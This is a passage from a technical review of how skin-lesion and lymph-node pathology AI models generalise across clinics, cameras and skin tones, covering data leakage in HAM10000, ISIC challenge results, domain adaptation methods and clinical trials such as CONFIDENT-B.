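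Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, provide a better estimate of the effect. They divided HAM10000 into five parts and tested on each in turn, first splitting by image and then by lesion. Splitting by lesion lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 85.0% for EfficientNet-B0, a pretrained image network, and from 87.0% to 82.5% for a pretrained ResNet-18. For their own network, trained from random weights, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.5%. Leakage therefore added between two and five percentage points to accuracy, with larger increases for the stronger networks.

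The effect can be much larger if researchers make altered copies of the images before splitting them. Galaxy Training Network's tutorial *GLEAM Image Learner* (2026) follows a published recipe that takes 100 images from each class and adds a mirror image of each. A random split of these 1,400 images gave 87% accuracy, but most test images had their own mirror image in the training set. Keeping all images of a lesion in the same subset gave 63%.

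A third comparison found almost no effect from leakage, but it is weak evidence. In UCSC OSPO's *Reproducing and addressing Data Leakage issue* (2024), a student repeated an earlier experiment without the leakage and got 78.6% accuracy instead of 78.9%. Each figure comes from only 478 images, with a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, and the student also changed other parts of the experiment.

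Some researchers now avoid the problem. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, for example, uses a cleaned version of HAM10000 in all but one of its experiments. But splitting by lesion can still put two moles from the same patient on opposite sides of the split. This is most likely in the MoleMax set, where most patients have several. The metadata give each lesion's number and body site and the patient's age and sex, but no patient number. *CAMEO* (2026) calls its split "patient-aware" although it groups images by lesion.

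Even without leakage, a model with high overall accuracy can miss many cancers. Vaussenat and colleagues' own network had an overall accuracy of about 81% and recognised 95.6% of the moles, but it missed more than half of the melanomas.

### What HAM10000 leaves out

Tschandl and colleagues excluded lesions with no pigment. Some melanomas have no pigment, and they are easy to overlook because they lack the usual brown or black colour. They also excluded lesions in the eye, under the nails and on mucous membranes such as the lining of the mouth. HAM10000 does include lesions on the palms and soles, but few of them are melanomas. *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets* (Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2023) found 218 suitable HAM10000 images from these sites, 15 of which showed melanoma.

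The seven classes cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions that the two clinics see. A model trained on them still assigns one of the seven to any other lesion, unless its developers add a way to leave a lesion unclassified.

HAM10000 also lacks poor photographs. Tschandl and colleagues removed images that were out of focus, showed a small lesion at too little magnification or were obscured by gel bubbles, but kept those with hairs. They warn that the dataset may differ from photographs users take themselves, especially users without medical training.

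HAM10000 also excludes lesions whose diagnosis remained uncertain after pathology, such as a probable mole that might have been turning into a melanoma. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes some of the cases that doctors find hardest. A random test set has the same gaps as the training set, so its score can't show how well a model classifies any of the excluded images.

### Skin tone

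HAM10000 does not record patients' skin tone, so researchers estimate it from the skin around the lesion. The usual measure is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180/π,

where *L*\* is the lightness of the skin in the image and *b*\* is how yellow it is. A higher angle means lighter skin. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) uses common thresholds to convert the angle to the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Above 55° is type I (very light), 41° to 55° is type II (light) and 28° to 40° is type III (intermediate). Brown and black skin, types V and VI, is below 10°.

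*Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) applied the measure to the images of the ISIC 2018 competition, which used HAM10000 as its training set. Most images had angles between 34.5° and 48°, in the range of skin types II and III. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Paxton, Kapo and colleagues, 2026) places most HAM10000 images in types I and II.

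The disagreement is to be expected, because the angle depends on lighting and colour processing. Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 20 has an angle of 37°, which is type III. If correcting a yellow cast lowers the yellowness to 15, the angle becomes 45°, which is type II. Tschandl and colleagues made this kind of correction, so the estimates for individual images are uncertain. Both studies still found mostly light skin.

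Paxton and colleagues also tested how well three networks outlined the lesions. The quality of the outlines was only weakly related to skin tone, but errors tended to be larger when there was little contrast between lesion and skin. They caution that the dataset has too few people with darker skin to show how performance changes for this group.

Neither a random split of HAM10000 nor a split by source can therefore test a model on dark skin. To run such a test, *CAMEO* had to assemble 100 images of darker skin from elsewhere in the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images. Half of the 100 images showed melanoma.

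### Testing on a source the model has not seen

Dividing HAM10000 into groups creates a domain shift only if the groups differ. *Deep Modeling and Optimization of Medical Image Classification* (2025) divides it at random among three simulated hospitals. This split is useful for studying how hospitals can train a model together, but all three hospitals have roughly the same mix of cameras and patients.

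*FedDAG* (2025) uses the six sources from *FLamby* and leaves each out of training in turn. The table gives the results of federated averaging on HAM10000's four sets. In this standard method, each site trains the model on its own images and a server averages the resulting weights. The last column gives the accuracy of calling every lesion a mole, calculated from the class counts.

| Source left out | AUC | Accuracy | Always answering "mole" |
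|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, MoleMax | 0.956 | 92.6% | 94.1% |
| Vienna, film | 0.954 | 76.9% | 79.7% |
| Vienna, since 2005 | 0.907 | 72.5% | 54.5% |
| Queensland | 0.737 | 40.2% | 35.5% |

The model's accuracy was 52 percentage points higher on MoleMax images than on Queensland ones, but much of that difference comes from the mix of diagnoses. Compared with a program that always answers "mole", the model was slightly less accurate on the MoleMax images and slightly more accurate on the Queensland ones.

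The AUC depends less on that mix, and it was also much lower for Queensland. The new clinic, camera and patient population may all have contributed, but the Queensland lesions may also be harder to classify, since each warranted a biopsy. Adding some Queensland images to the training set would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of domain shift, as a single extra slide did for Camelyon17.

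Splitting by source has other limits. Three of the four sets come from the same department, so leaving out one of them mainly tests a change of camera, period and type of patient. Only a split between Vienna and Queensland tests a new clinic. But if researchers use HAM10000 alone and leave out Queensland, some classes become too small, with only 32 akiec images for training and three vascular lesions for testing. Researchers who split the Vienna sets also need to check lesion IDs, because the department photographed some melanomas with both MoleMax and the DermLite FOTO.

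Pairing HAM10000 with another collection avoids some of these problems. Fogelberg and colleagues train models on HAM10000 and test them on images from Barcelona and New York, grouped by patient age and body site. Their main groups contain lesions on the body, excluding the head, neck, palms and soles, in patients over 30. Melanomas make up 9.9% of this group in HAM10000 and 41.3% in the Barcelona collection, and the rest are moles. Even with age and body site roughly matched, a change in accuracy could therefore reflect the difference in melanoma prevalence as well as the new hospital's images.

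The second collection must also be separate from HAM10000. ISIC 2019 is a popular set of 25,331 skin images. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) notes that it includes HAM10000, which accounts for about 40% of its images. Unless researchers remove these before using ISIC 2019 as an outside test, they will be testing the model partly on its own training data.

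## How do skin-lesion models do on images from other clinics?

Skin-lesion models usually do worse on images from other clinics, and sometimes they do no better than guessing. In *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, Chamarthi, Fogelberg and colleagues (2023) trained a network on HAM10000 to tell melanomas from moles. Its AUC was 0.65 on images from a Barcelona hospital and 0.51 on images from a New York one. Training a network on a new clinic's unlabelled images as well recovered part of the loss. Models do even worse on ordinary photographs taken without a dermatoscope.

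### The ISIC challenges of 2018 and 2019

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin images and runs competitions for programs that classify them. The 2018 competition used HAM10000. According to *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, Tschandl and colleagues compared the competition's entries with 511 human readers, a mix of dermatologists, trainees and general practitioners.

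The organisers deliberately made the 2019 competition harder. Its 25,331 training images came from HAM10000 and from BCN20000, a collection from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, according to *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). The organisers meant BCN20000 to be closer to everyday practice, with images of varying quality. The 8,238 test images showed the eight diagnoses in the training set, plus others absent from it, which the programs were supposed to put in a ninth class.

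The best of 129 image-only entries had a balanced accuracy of 63.6%, compared with an earlier benchmark of 86.1% on HAM10000. Part of this drop comes from the ninth class, of which the best entry recognised only 1.6%. That entry's average over the other eight classes was therefore about (9 × 63.6 − 1.6)/8 = 71.4%, so the ninth class accounts for roughly a third of the drop.

In the most quoted result, the best program's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. Both collections supplied training images, so neither was a new clinic, and the gap mainly shows that the Barcelona images were harder, although Combalia and colleagues take it as a sign of poor generalisation. The ninth class was not the main reason for the gap, since without it the median entry still scored 68% on HAM10000 and 49% on the Barcelona images. The average AUC fell much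 less, from 0.981 to 0.907.

Only the images from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina came from clinics absent from training, and the comparison between HAM10000 and Barcelona doesn't separate them out. They are probably the group labelled "external" in Combalia and colleagues' breakdown by source. In that group, the 25 best programs recognised 75% of melanomas and 92% of moles, compared with 70% and 81% overall. If "external" does refer to these images, the programs performed well on melanomas and moles from new clinics, though the images may also have been easier than Barcelona's.

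### Diseases absent from training

Several teams tried to make their programs recognise unfamiliar diseases. Some let a program reject all eight known diagnoses. Others used the entropy of its predicted probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is high when the program spreads its probability over many diagnoses and zero when it is certain of one. This works only if the program is unsure about unfamiliar diseases, and a network can be confidently wrong. The best team trained on extra images of healthy skin, warts and cysts, but it still recognised almost none of the unfamiliar diseases in the test set.

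The 25 best programs put 11% of these images in the ninth class, about as many as random guessing among nine classes would. They classified 47% as malignant: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Most of the images showed scars or benign inflammation, and Combalia and colleagues suspect that their pink colour made them look like basal cell carcinoma. A clinic that followed these predictions would perform many unnecessary biopsies.

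Eighteen dermatologists also classified samples of the test images. They recognised 26% of the unfamiliar diseases, compared with 6% for the programs. For most familiar diagnoses, the three best programs did better than the dermatologists. These programs recognised 91% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with 70% for the dermatologists, and 76% of moles, compared with 56%.

Comparing doctors with a program on photographs alone puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because in a clinic they can question and examine the patient. *Assessment of deep neural networks* gives some idea of how much this matters. On 10,315 cases from one hospital, the doctors who treated the patients gave the right diagnosis first in 65.4% of cases, averaged over diagnoses, compared with 42.6% for the program. In a separate test on photographs, the program was about as good as 44 dermatologists at judging whether a lesion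 was malignant. In the hospital test, the program's average AUC over the 32 diagnoses was 0.931, so a program can have a high AUC and still get the first diagnosis wrong in more than half the cases.

### Pen marks, missing pigment and the camera

Doctors often mark skin lesions with ink, and may do so more often before surgery. A model could therefore learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. It could also learn to rely on rulers or the black borders that some dermatoscopes leave around an image.

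In the 2019 results, the 25 best programs recognised 71% of melanomas in images without pen marks, but only 53% in images with them. They classified 23% of the marked melanomas as moles, compared with 13% of the unmarked ones. These results don't fit the simple explanation that the programs treated ink as a sign of melanoma, because they should then have recognised more of the marked melanomas. Pen marks did raise the share of moles classified as melanoma, but only from 7.6% to 9.8%.

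These comparisons involve different lesions, so the ink may not be the cause. Doctors might mark lesions that are hard to see or have unclear edges. Photographing the same lesion before and after someone draws beside it would separate the two explanations.

Missing pigment made a larger difference. The programs recognised 83% of pigmented moles but 35% of unpigmented ones, and 71% of pigmented melanomas but 46% of unpigmented ones. They misclassified about a quarter of each unpigmented group as basal cell carcinoma. A developer who tests only on HAM10000 cannot find this weakness because the dataset excludes unpigmented lesions. The programs also recognised only 35% of moles with crusts.

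The programs correctly classified 99.0% of the moles in Vienna's MoleMax images but none of the melanomas, which is the clearest hint of a shortcut. A program that recognised the camera and answered "mole" would produce this pattern. However, the test set probably contained very few MoleMax melanomas, and melanomas that doctors catch during monitoring may be small and look like moles on any camera.

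### Separating site, age and body location

Images from a new clinic usually differ in several ways at once. To separate these differences, Fogelberg and colleagues grouped their images by clinic, age and body location. They trained on the main HAM10000 group and tested on ten others, each of which differed from it in at least one way. The New York images came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

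Fogelberg and colleagues measured how much each group differed from the training group, using 250 random images from each and repeating the comparison 30 times. One measure was the cosine similarity between the features *a* and *b* that a pretrained network produces for two images,

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction. The other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the images directly, without a network. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*,

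JS = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*).

This measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The researchers calculated both measures separately for melanomas and moles, so that a difference in the share of melanomas would not be mistaken for a change in the images.

Both measures showed a clear gap between the HAM10000 groups and those from the other two hospitals. Differences in age or body location within HAM10000 produced smaller gaps. The Barcelona images were further from the training images than the New York images were.

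Chamarthi and colleagues used the same groups to test eight methods that use unlabelled images to adapt a network to a new clinic. The table gives the AUC of a ResNet-50 without adaptation and with DANN, one of the most consistent of the eight.

| Test images | Melanomas / all images | No adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, aged 30 or under | 25 / 557 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| HAM10000, head and neck | 99 / 220 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
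| HAM10000, palms and soles | 15 / 218 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Barcelona, body, over 30 | 1,918 / 4,639 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Barcelona, aged 30 or under | 71 / 879 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Barcelona, head and neck | 612 / 932 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Barcelona, palms and soles | 192 / 297 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| New York, body, over 30 | 565 / 1,847 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| New York, aged 30 or under | 37 / 464 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New York, head and neck | 175 / 292 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

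The network did worse in New York than in Barcelona for every comparable group except young patients, even though the New York images were more like the training images on measures of similarity. A developer who used these measures to choose the safer hospital would have chosen the wrong one. The measures include every difference between two sets of images, even differences that don't affect the diagnosis, and they don't show how difficult the lesions are.

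A patient's age can affect a model's performance as much as the clinic does. The network's AUC was 0.65 both for young patients in HAM10000 and for older patients in Barcelona. One reason for the low score in young patients may be that melanomas in children often lack the features doctors look for in adults. But the young group had only 25 melanomas, so the matching scores could be a coincidence.

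### Learning from the new clinic's unlabelled images

DANN penalises features that reveal the clinic to a second classifier. The part of the network that produces the features minimises

diagnosis loss − λ × clinic loss,

where the clinic loss is the second classifier's error and λ again sets the strength of the penalty. The first loss uses only the labelled training images, and the second uses images from both clinics.

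All eight methods improved the AUC for the main Barcelona group, to between 0.67 and 0.78, and helped on most of the other groups. DANN had lowered accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS, where tumour was much rarer in the unlabelled patches than in the labelled ones. Chamarthi and colleagues balanced the two diagnoses in each training batch, and 41% of the main Barcelona group are melanomas, so the mix of diagnoses was much more similar between the two clinics. This may be why matching the clinics' features did less harm.

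The exact gains are uncertain. Chamarthi and colleagues kept the best of 20 training passes in each of five rounds of cross-validation, and they may have chosen it by its score on the new clinic's labelled images. If so, the results are too high, because a clinic without labels could not make that choice. The error would be largest for small groups. For example, the 15 melanomas on palms and soles in HAM10000 leave only three per round, and a pass could easily get all three right by chance.

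Even after adaptation, the AUC in New York was 0.62, which is too low to be useful. A hospital that can label a few images could also try active domain adaptation, in which a program selects which images experts should label. Ye (2024), in *Enhancing Skin Lesion Classification Generalization with Active Domain Adaptation*, combined five such methods with pretraining on skin images and reports that this can improve generalisation on ten datasets. *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that adapting from several source datasets at once also reduced bias against under-represented groups.

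### From the dermatoscope to ordinary photographs

Patients who photograph a lesion with a phone usually do so without a dermatoscope. An ordinary photograph shows more of the surrounding skin and less of the fine structure inside the lesion, and it includes shadows and reflections that a dermatoscope would suppress. These photographs therefore differ from a dermatoscopic model's training data in the type of image as well as the clinic.

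In *Contrastive Meta-Domain Adaptation for Robust Skin Lesion Classification*, Mota, Cunha and colleagues (2026) trained a network on HAM10000 and tested it on two sets of phone photographs. Accuracy was 35% on PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection, and 12% on Diverse Dermatology Images, which covers a wide range of skin tones. Accuracy may be low partly because the diagnoses don't correspond exactly between datasets.

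Their remedy first trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. It then recolours and blurs the HAM10000 images to match a sample of the phone photographs, and trains on both. Accuracy rose to 88% and 79%. But this training used labelled photographs from the same collections as the test images, so the results show what a clinic could gain by supplying its own labelled data, not how well the network would do at a new clinic.

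Studies from one group at Manchester Metropolitan University differ on whether labels from the new domain help. In *Domain Adaptation for Skin Lesion*, Sultana, Lu and colleagues (2025) assembled a varied set of photographs called IMPS and found that methods that don't use labels from the new domain, particularly DANN, generalised better than methods that do. In *Selective Alignment Transfer for Domain Adaptation in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Sultana, Lu and colleagues then proposed a method that uses labels from both domains and gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, so that the network can suppress features that don't carry over.

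When the network learned from dermatoscopic images and photographs from the Derm7pt collection, this method reached an AUC of 0.825 on the photographs, compared with 0.727 for DANN. On a second pair of datasets, both methods reached 0.726. On phone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, the new method reached 0.767 and the best alternative 0.724, but the test set had only about ten melanomas. With so few, the standard error of an AUC is nearly 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

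A stricter test comes from the same group's later work. Sultana, Yap and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiDA-M*, adapted networks using one collection, MILK10K, and then tested them on others without further training. Their own method relies on MONET, a foundation model that estimates how likely an image is to show concepts such as ulceration. A "teacher" network turns these estimates into a scale γ and a shift β for its image features *v*,

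*u* = γ ⊙ *v* + β,

where ⊙ multiplies the features one by one. A "student" network then learns to reproduce *u* and the teacher's predictions from the image alone, so it doesn't need MONET in use. The table shows the AUC for telling melanoma from all other lesions.

| Test images | No adaptation | DANN | CoFiDA-M student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILK10K, dermatoscopic | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| HAM10000, dermatoscopic | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
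| MIDAS, dermatoscopic | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Derm7pt, dermatoscopic | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| MILK10K, photographs | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| MIDAS, photographs | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, photographs | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Derm7pt, photographs | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Within MILK10K, switching from dermatoscopic images to photographs lowered the unadapted network's score by 0.10. Switching to another collection of dermatoscopic images lowered it by between 0.10 and 0.30. So changing the collection reduced the score at least as much as losing the dermatoscope, and the two changes together left it close to chance. DANN barely helped on unfamiliar photographs.

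Sultana and colleagues emphasise melanoma sensitivity, which, averaged over the four sets of photographs, rose from 56% without adaptation to 78% for their student model. Sensitivity alone is misleading for some of the sets. On Derm7pt it was 91%, but the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than ranking lesions at random. A random ranking that flags 91% of melanomas will also flag about 91% of other lesions. The gains on MIDAS and Fitzpatrick17k are more convincing because the AUC rose too.

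### Skin tone

There is much less evidence on skin tone than on cameras and clinics. Combalia and colleagues had no skin-tone labels for the 2019 competition images and presumed from the clinics' locations that the patients were not very diverse, so their results can't show whether the programs did worse on darker skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues released Diverse Dermatology Images in 2022 to allow comparisons between skin tones. However, Mota and colleagues report only overall accuracy on the collection, which was 12% before adaptation and 79% afterwards. The 12% reflects the combined effects of skin tone, phone cameras and different diagnoses, and even at 79% overall, accuracy could differ greatly between light and dark skin.

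A model can work about as well in patients with darker skin as it did in development. *Artificial intelligence for skin cancer detection and classification for clinical environment*, a systematic review, describes an app by Pangti and colleagues that diagnoses 40 skin conditions. Its first diagnosis was correct for 76.9% of stored photographs and for 75.1% of cases in a clinical study of patients of colour. The average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The review gives no figures for a group with lighter skin, so these results don't show whether the app was equally accurate across skin tones.

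A fair test would report sensitivity and specificity separately for each range of skin tone, with enough cancers in each. If only ten patients with dark skin have melanoma, a program that finds eight of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 94%. *DermAI* (2026), which describes a phone system for collecting skin images, attributes the failure of models in public healthcare to limited diversity and the lack of common photography standards. More varied images would help both training and testing.

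### Dermatology foundation models

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* introduced PanDerm in June 2025. The model learned from more than two million images from 11 institutions. The images include dermatoscopic images, ordinary photographs, whole-body photographs and microscope slides. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts and to match features from CLIP, a general image-and-text model.

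PanDerm's developers tested it on melanoma diagnosis with images from seven outside medical centres. It had a higher AUC than the other pretrained models on all seven sets. Three of the sets were ordinary photographs, which the melanoma classifier had not seen in training, and on those PanDerm led by 2.1% to 4.0%. This is good evidence that pretraining on skin images helps at new clinics, but the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy PanDerm loses between a familiar clinic and a new one.

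On four representative datasets, PanDerm also matched the other models using only 10% to 30% of the labelled images, so a clinic would need to label fewer of its own cases to retrain the classifier.

PanDerm's developers also compared it with BiomedGPT, a general biomedical model that handles both images and text. PanDerm's AUC for melanoma was 20.9% higher. In another comparison, PanDerm led by 14.3% when both models kept their pretrained features fixed, but by only 5.1% when further training could adjust all of BiomedGPT's weights. These comparisons predate the general-purpose models of 2026 and don't measure performance at new clinics separately.

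Such tests are convincing only if the test images were absent from pretraining. The ISIC archive is public, like the Camelyon slides, so a model trained on images from across the internet could have seen its images, perhaps with their diagnoses. SwAVDerm, one of the models in the PanDerm comparison, was trained on skin images found through search engines, so overlap is a real possibility.

Private images reduce this risk but don't remove it. A foundation model can have been pretrained on images from a clinic even if the small classifier built on it was not. Two of HAM10000's three creators worked on PanDerm, as did researchers from Vienna and Queensland, where HAM10000's images came from. That doesn't show any overlap, but it is a reason to check the pretraining data for the same clinics and patients as well as for identical files. Even images without diagnoses can help prepare a model for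 a clinic, as SwAV's result on Camelyon17-WILDS showed. Testing on photographs taken after pretraining ended, at a clinic that supplied none of the pretraining images, would avoid reusing either images or clinics.

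## Do benchmark scores predict results in clinical use?

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to results in clinical use, which can be better or worse than the scores suggest. A lymph-node model good enough to have won the Camelyon16 competition did badly on routine slides in New York, while a commercial product outlined nearly every sizeable metastasis in a trial in Utrecht. In a skin-lesion trial, an algorithm that had outperformed experts in experiments did worse than specialists in the clinic. Clinical results depend heavily on factors that most benchmarks leave out, such as how rare the disease is, how a program combines its results into one answer, and what doctors do with that answer.

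### From patches to slides

Suppose a slide has 20,000 patches of tissue, 100 of which (0.5%) contain tumour, and a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, such as Camelyon17-WILDS, 98% of the patches it flags would contain tumour. On this slide, it flags 98 of the 100 tumour patches and 398 of the 19,900 normal ones, so only about one in five of the patches it flags (98 of 496) contains tumour.

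A tumour-free slide of the same size would produce 400 false alarms. The simplest way to classify a whole slide is to call it positive if any patch is positive. With this model, that rule would call every slide positive. *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella, Hanna and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single wrong patch is enough to change the result. If errors were independent, getting a negative result on 95% of tumour-free slides would require the model to wrongly flag no more than about one normal patch in 390,000.

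Developers can instead require several flagged patches side by side. The table shows the effect on a tumour-free slide, again assuming independent errors and a square grid of non-overlapping patches.

| Flagged patches required | Expected false alarms | Chance of a false positive slide |
|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | Almost 100% |
| Two side by side | 16 | Almost 100% |
| Three in a row | 0.32 | 27% |
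| Four in a row | 0.006 | 0.6% |

These rules help less than the table suggests because real errors are not independent. A fold in the tissue or a cluster of normal immune cells can cover several neighbouring patches and trigger a false alarm in all of them. The rules also miss small tumours. A rule that requires three patches would miss many of the smallest lesions in Ahmed and Namira's data.

A second program can learn how to combine the patches. Campanella and colleagues tried one that used features of the tumour map, such as the number and size of suspicious areas. On prostate biopsies it greatly reduced false positives but missed too many cancers. Another program processed the features of the most suspicious patches in sequence. It raised the AUC from 0.986 to 0.991 for prostate cancer, but the AUC for lymph nodes stayed at 0.965.

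A model can also score well on whole slides while missing tumours, because it needs to find only one of a slide's tumours to call the slide positive. *Artificial Intelligence Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection* reports that LYNA, a model trained on 270 Camelyon16 slides, had an AUC of 99% for whole slides but a sensitivity of 91% for individual tumours.

### A Camelyon16 model in New York

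Campanella and colleagues rebuilt the method that won Camelyon16, with some changes, and trained it on the competition's 270 training slides. They tested it on 1,473 lymph-node slides from routine work at Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK). They also trained a model on about 6,900 MSK slides, using only the diagnoses in the pathology reports as labels, and tested it on Camelyon16. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test slides.

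| Training slides | Camelyon16 test slides | MSK test slides |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16, with outlined tumours | 0.930 | 0.727 |
| MSK, with reported diagnoses | 0.899 | 0.965 |

The MSK slides were varied and often difficult. Some came from patients who had already had chemotherapy, some were frozen sections made quickly during surgery, and many had air bubbles, folds or blurred areas. But the second model scored 0.965 on the same slides, so difficulty alone cannot explain the first model's 0.727. The second model was also trained on about 25 times as many slides and used a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of domain shift.

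Some of the MSK labels were wrong, often because the scanned slide did not contain the tumour described in the report. Correcting 23 labels raised the second model's AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. The corrected figure is probably too high, since pathologists re-examined only the slides the model had got wrong. Label errors on that scale would explain very little of the first model's shortfall.

Campanella and colleagues also measured smaller shifts with a prostate model trained on slides prepared at MSK. Its AUC fell by 3 points when they rescanned slides on another make of scanner, and by about 6 points on 12,727 slides prepared at other institutions. Most of the second drop was in specificity, so the main effect would have been extra work for pathologists. Those institutions had sent the slides for a second opinion, so the slides were probably harder than average.

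### A five-hospital model in Sweden

Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, tested a stronger model on slides from Linköping in Sweden. Its developers at Radboud had trained it on Camelyon slides from all five hospitals, with random changes to colour, contrast and sharpness. Jarkman and colleagues then retrained it with 118 local slides added to the Camelyon ones.

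Some of the study's local slides showed sentinel nodes, the first nodes that a tumour drains to, as in Camelyon. The others came from axillary dissections, in which a surgeon removes as many nodes as possible from the armpit, often after an earlier operation. Jarkman and colleagues left out slides with only isolated tumour cells. The lesion score in the table is the share of metastases the model found, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0.25 to 8 per tumour-free slide.

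| Test slides | AUC before | AUC after | Lesion score before | Lesion score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 (129) | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.838 | 0.825 |
| Linköping, sentinel nodes (51) | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.744 | 0.774 |
| Linköping, axillary dissections (17) | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.758 |

The local test sets were small, with 17 and 7 positive slides. The 95% interval for the AUC of 0.929 ran from 0.800 to 0.998, so the drop on sentinel nodes could be due to chance. The fall in the lesion score on axillary dissections is more convincing (p = 0.012).

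The drop in performance on sentinel nodes may have been due more to the patients' type of cancer than to the stain. Lobular breast cancer, whose cells are harder to spot, accounted for 35% of the positive sentinel-node slides in Linköping and 12% of those in Camelyon16. Without the lobular cases, the original model's AUC in Linköping was 0.992. Correcting the colours would not help a model detect a type of cancer that is under-represented in its training data.

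The change of operation had a much clearer effect on false alarms. On 259 tumour-free slides from axillary dissections, the original model made 9,088 false detections, about 35 per slide. Causes included dead fat and reactions to foreign material, both common after earlier surgery. Retraining, including extra training on normal areas that a model had mistaken for tumour, cut the rate to 1.3 per slide. The rate may be higher for new patients, because the retrained model's training data probably included other tissue from some of these patients.

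Even with the retrained model, a person would have had to check the results. The model missed none of the positive slides in the two local test sets, and it found a small metastasis that the pathologists had overlooked. But it labelled 18 of the 43 tumour-free slides as containing a micrometastasis. Its AUC could still be close to 1 because the real metastases scored higher than the false detections, even though many of them also passed the threshold.

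### A trial with pathologists in Utrecht

*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes CONFIDENT-B, a trial in routine practice at University Medical Center Utrecht that covered 190 sets of sentinel nodes. Pathologists worked with or without a commercial app from Visiopharm, alternating every two weeks. The app outlines suspicious cells for the pathologist to check, in red, orange or yellow from most to least suspicious. If pathologists saw no tumour on the H&E slides, the laboratory stained more sections for cytokeratin to look for missed cells.

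The table shows how many metastases pathologists found on the H&E slides. The last column covers both groups and counts a metastasis as found if the app outlined it in any colour.

| Type of metastasis | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with app | App alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |
| Micrometastasis | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 24 |
| Macrometastasis | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |

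The increase for micrometastases, from 50% to 80%, is large but is based on 24 cases and could be chance. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes a laboratory experiment by Steiner and colleagues in which six pathologists read 70 slides with and without an algorithm. Their sensitivity for micrometastases was also higher with the algorithm, at 91% compared with 83% without it.

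The trial mainly tested whether the app reduced the need for cytokeratin stains. Pathologists needed the stain to find 40% of metastases with the app and 44% without it, a ratio of 0.91 with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.65. But the group with the app happened to have fewer large metastases, which rarely need the stain. After van Dooijeweert and colleagues adjusted for size, the ratio was 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88). The adjustment is reasonable, but the evidence of a benefit depends on it, and there were only 59 metastases.

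Pathologists also read the H&E slides faster with the app, in 3 minutes 41 seconds instead of 6 minutes 4 seconds. These times come from 27 readings, 23 of them by the same pathologist.

### What a pathologist's review changes

The app made about 10 false outlines per slide in the Utrecht trial, or roughly 95 for a typical set of nine slides. Used alone, with every outline counted as tumour, it would have classified nearly every patient as positive. Pathologists could easily recognise most of the false outlines as blood vessels, immune cells or nerves.

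Review also makes the 496 alarms in the earlier example more manageable. The 98 correct ones probably lie close together, so a pathologist may need only one look to confirm the tumour and can then skip many of the other alarms. A tumour-free slide takes more work because the pathologist has to explain every alarm. In the Utrecht trial, 69% of the sets of nodes were tumour-free.

A reviewer can also reject a correct alarm. Let *m* be the share of metastases that the app outlines, *a* the share of those that the pathologist accepts, and *u* the share of the remaining metastases that the pathologist finds without help. The sensitivity of the two together is

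*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *u*.

If the app outlines 95% of metastases and the pathologist accepts 95% of those but looks nowhere else, the combined sensitivity is 90%, lower than the app's own. If the pathologist also finds half of the metastases the app missed, the combined sensitivity rises to about 93%.

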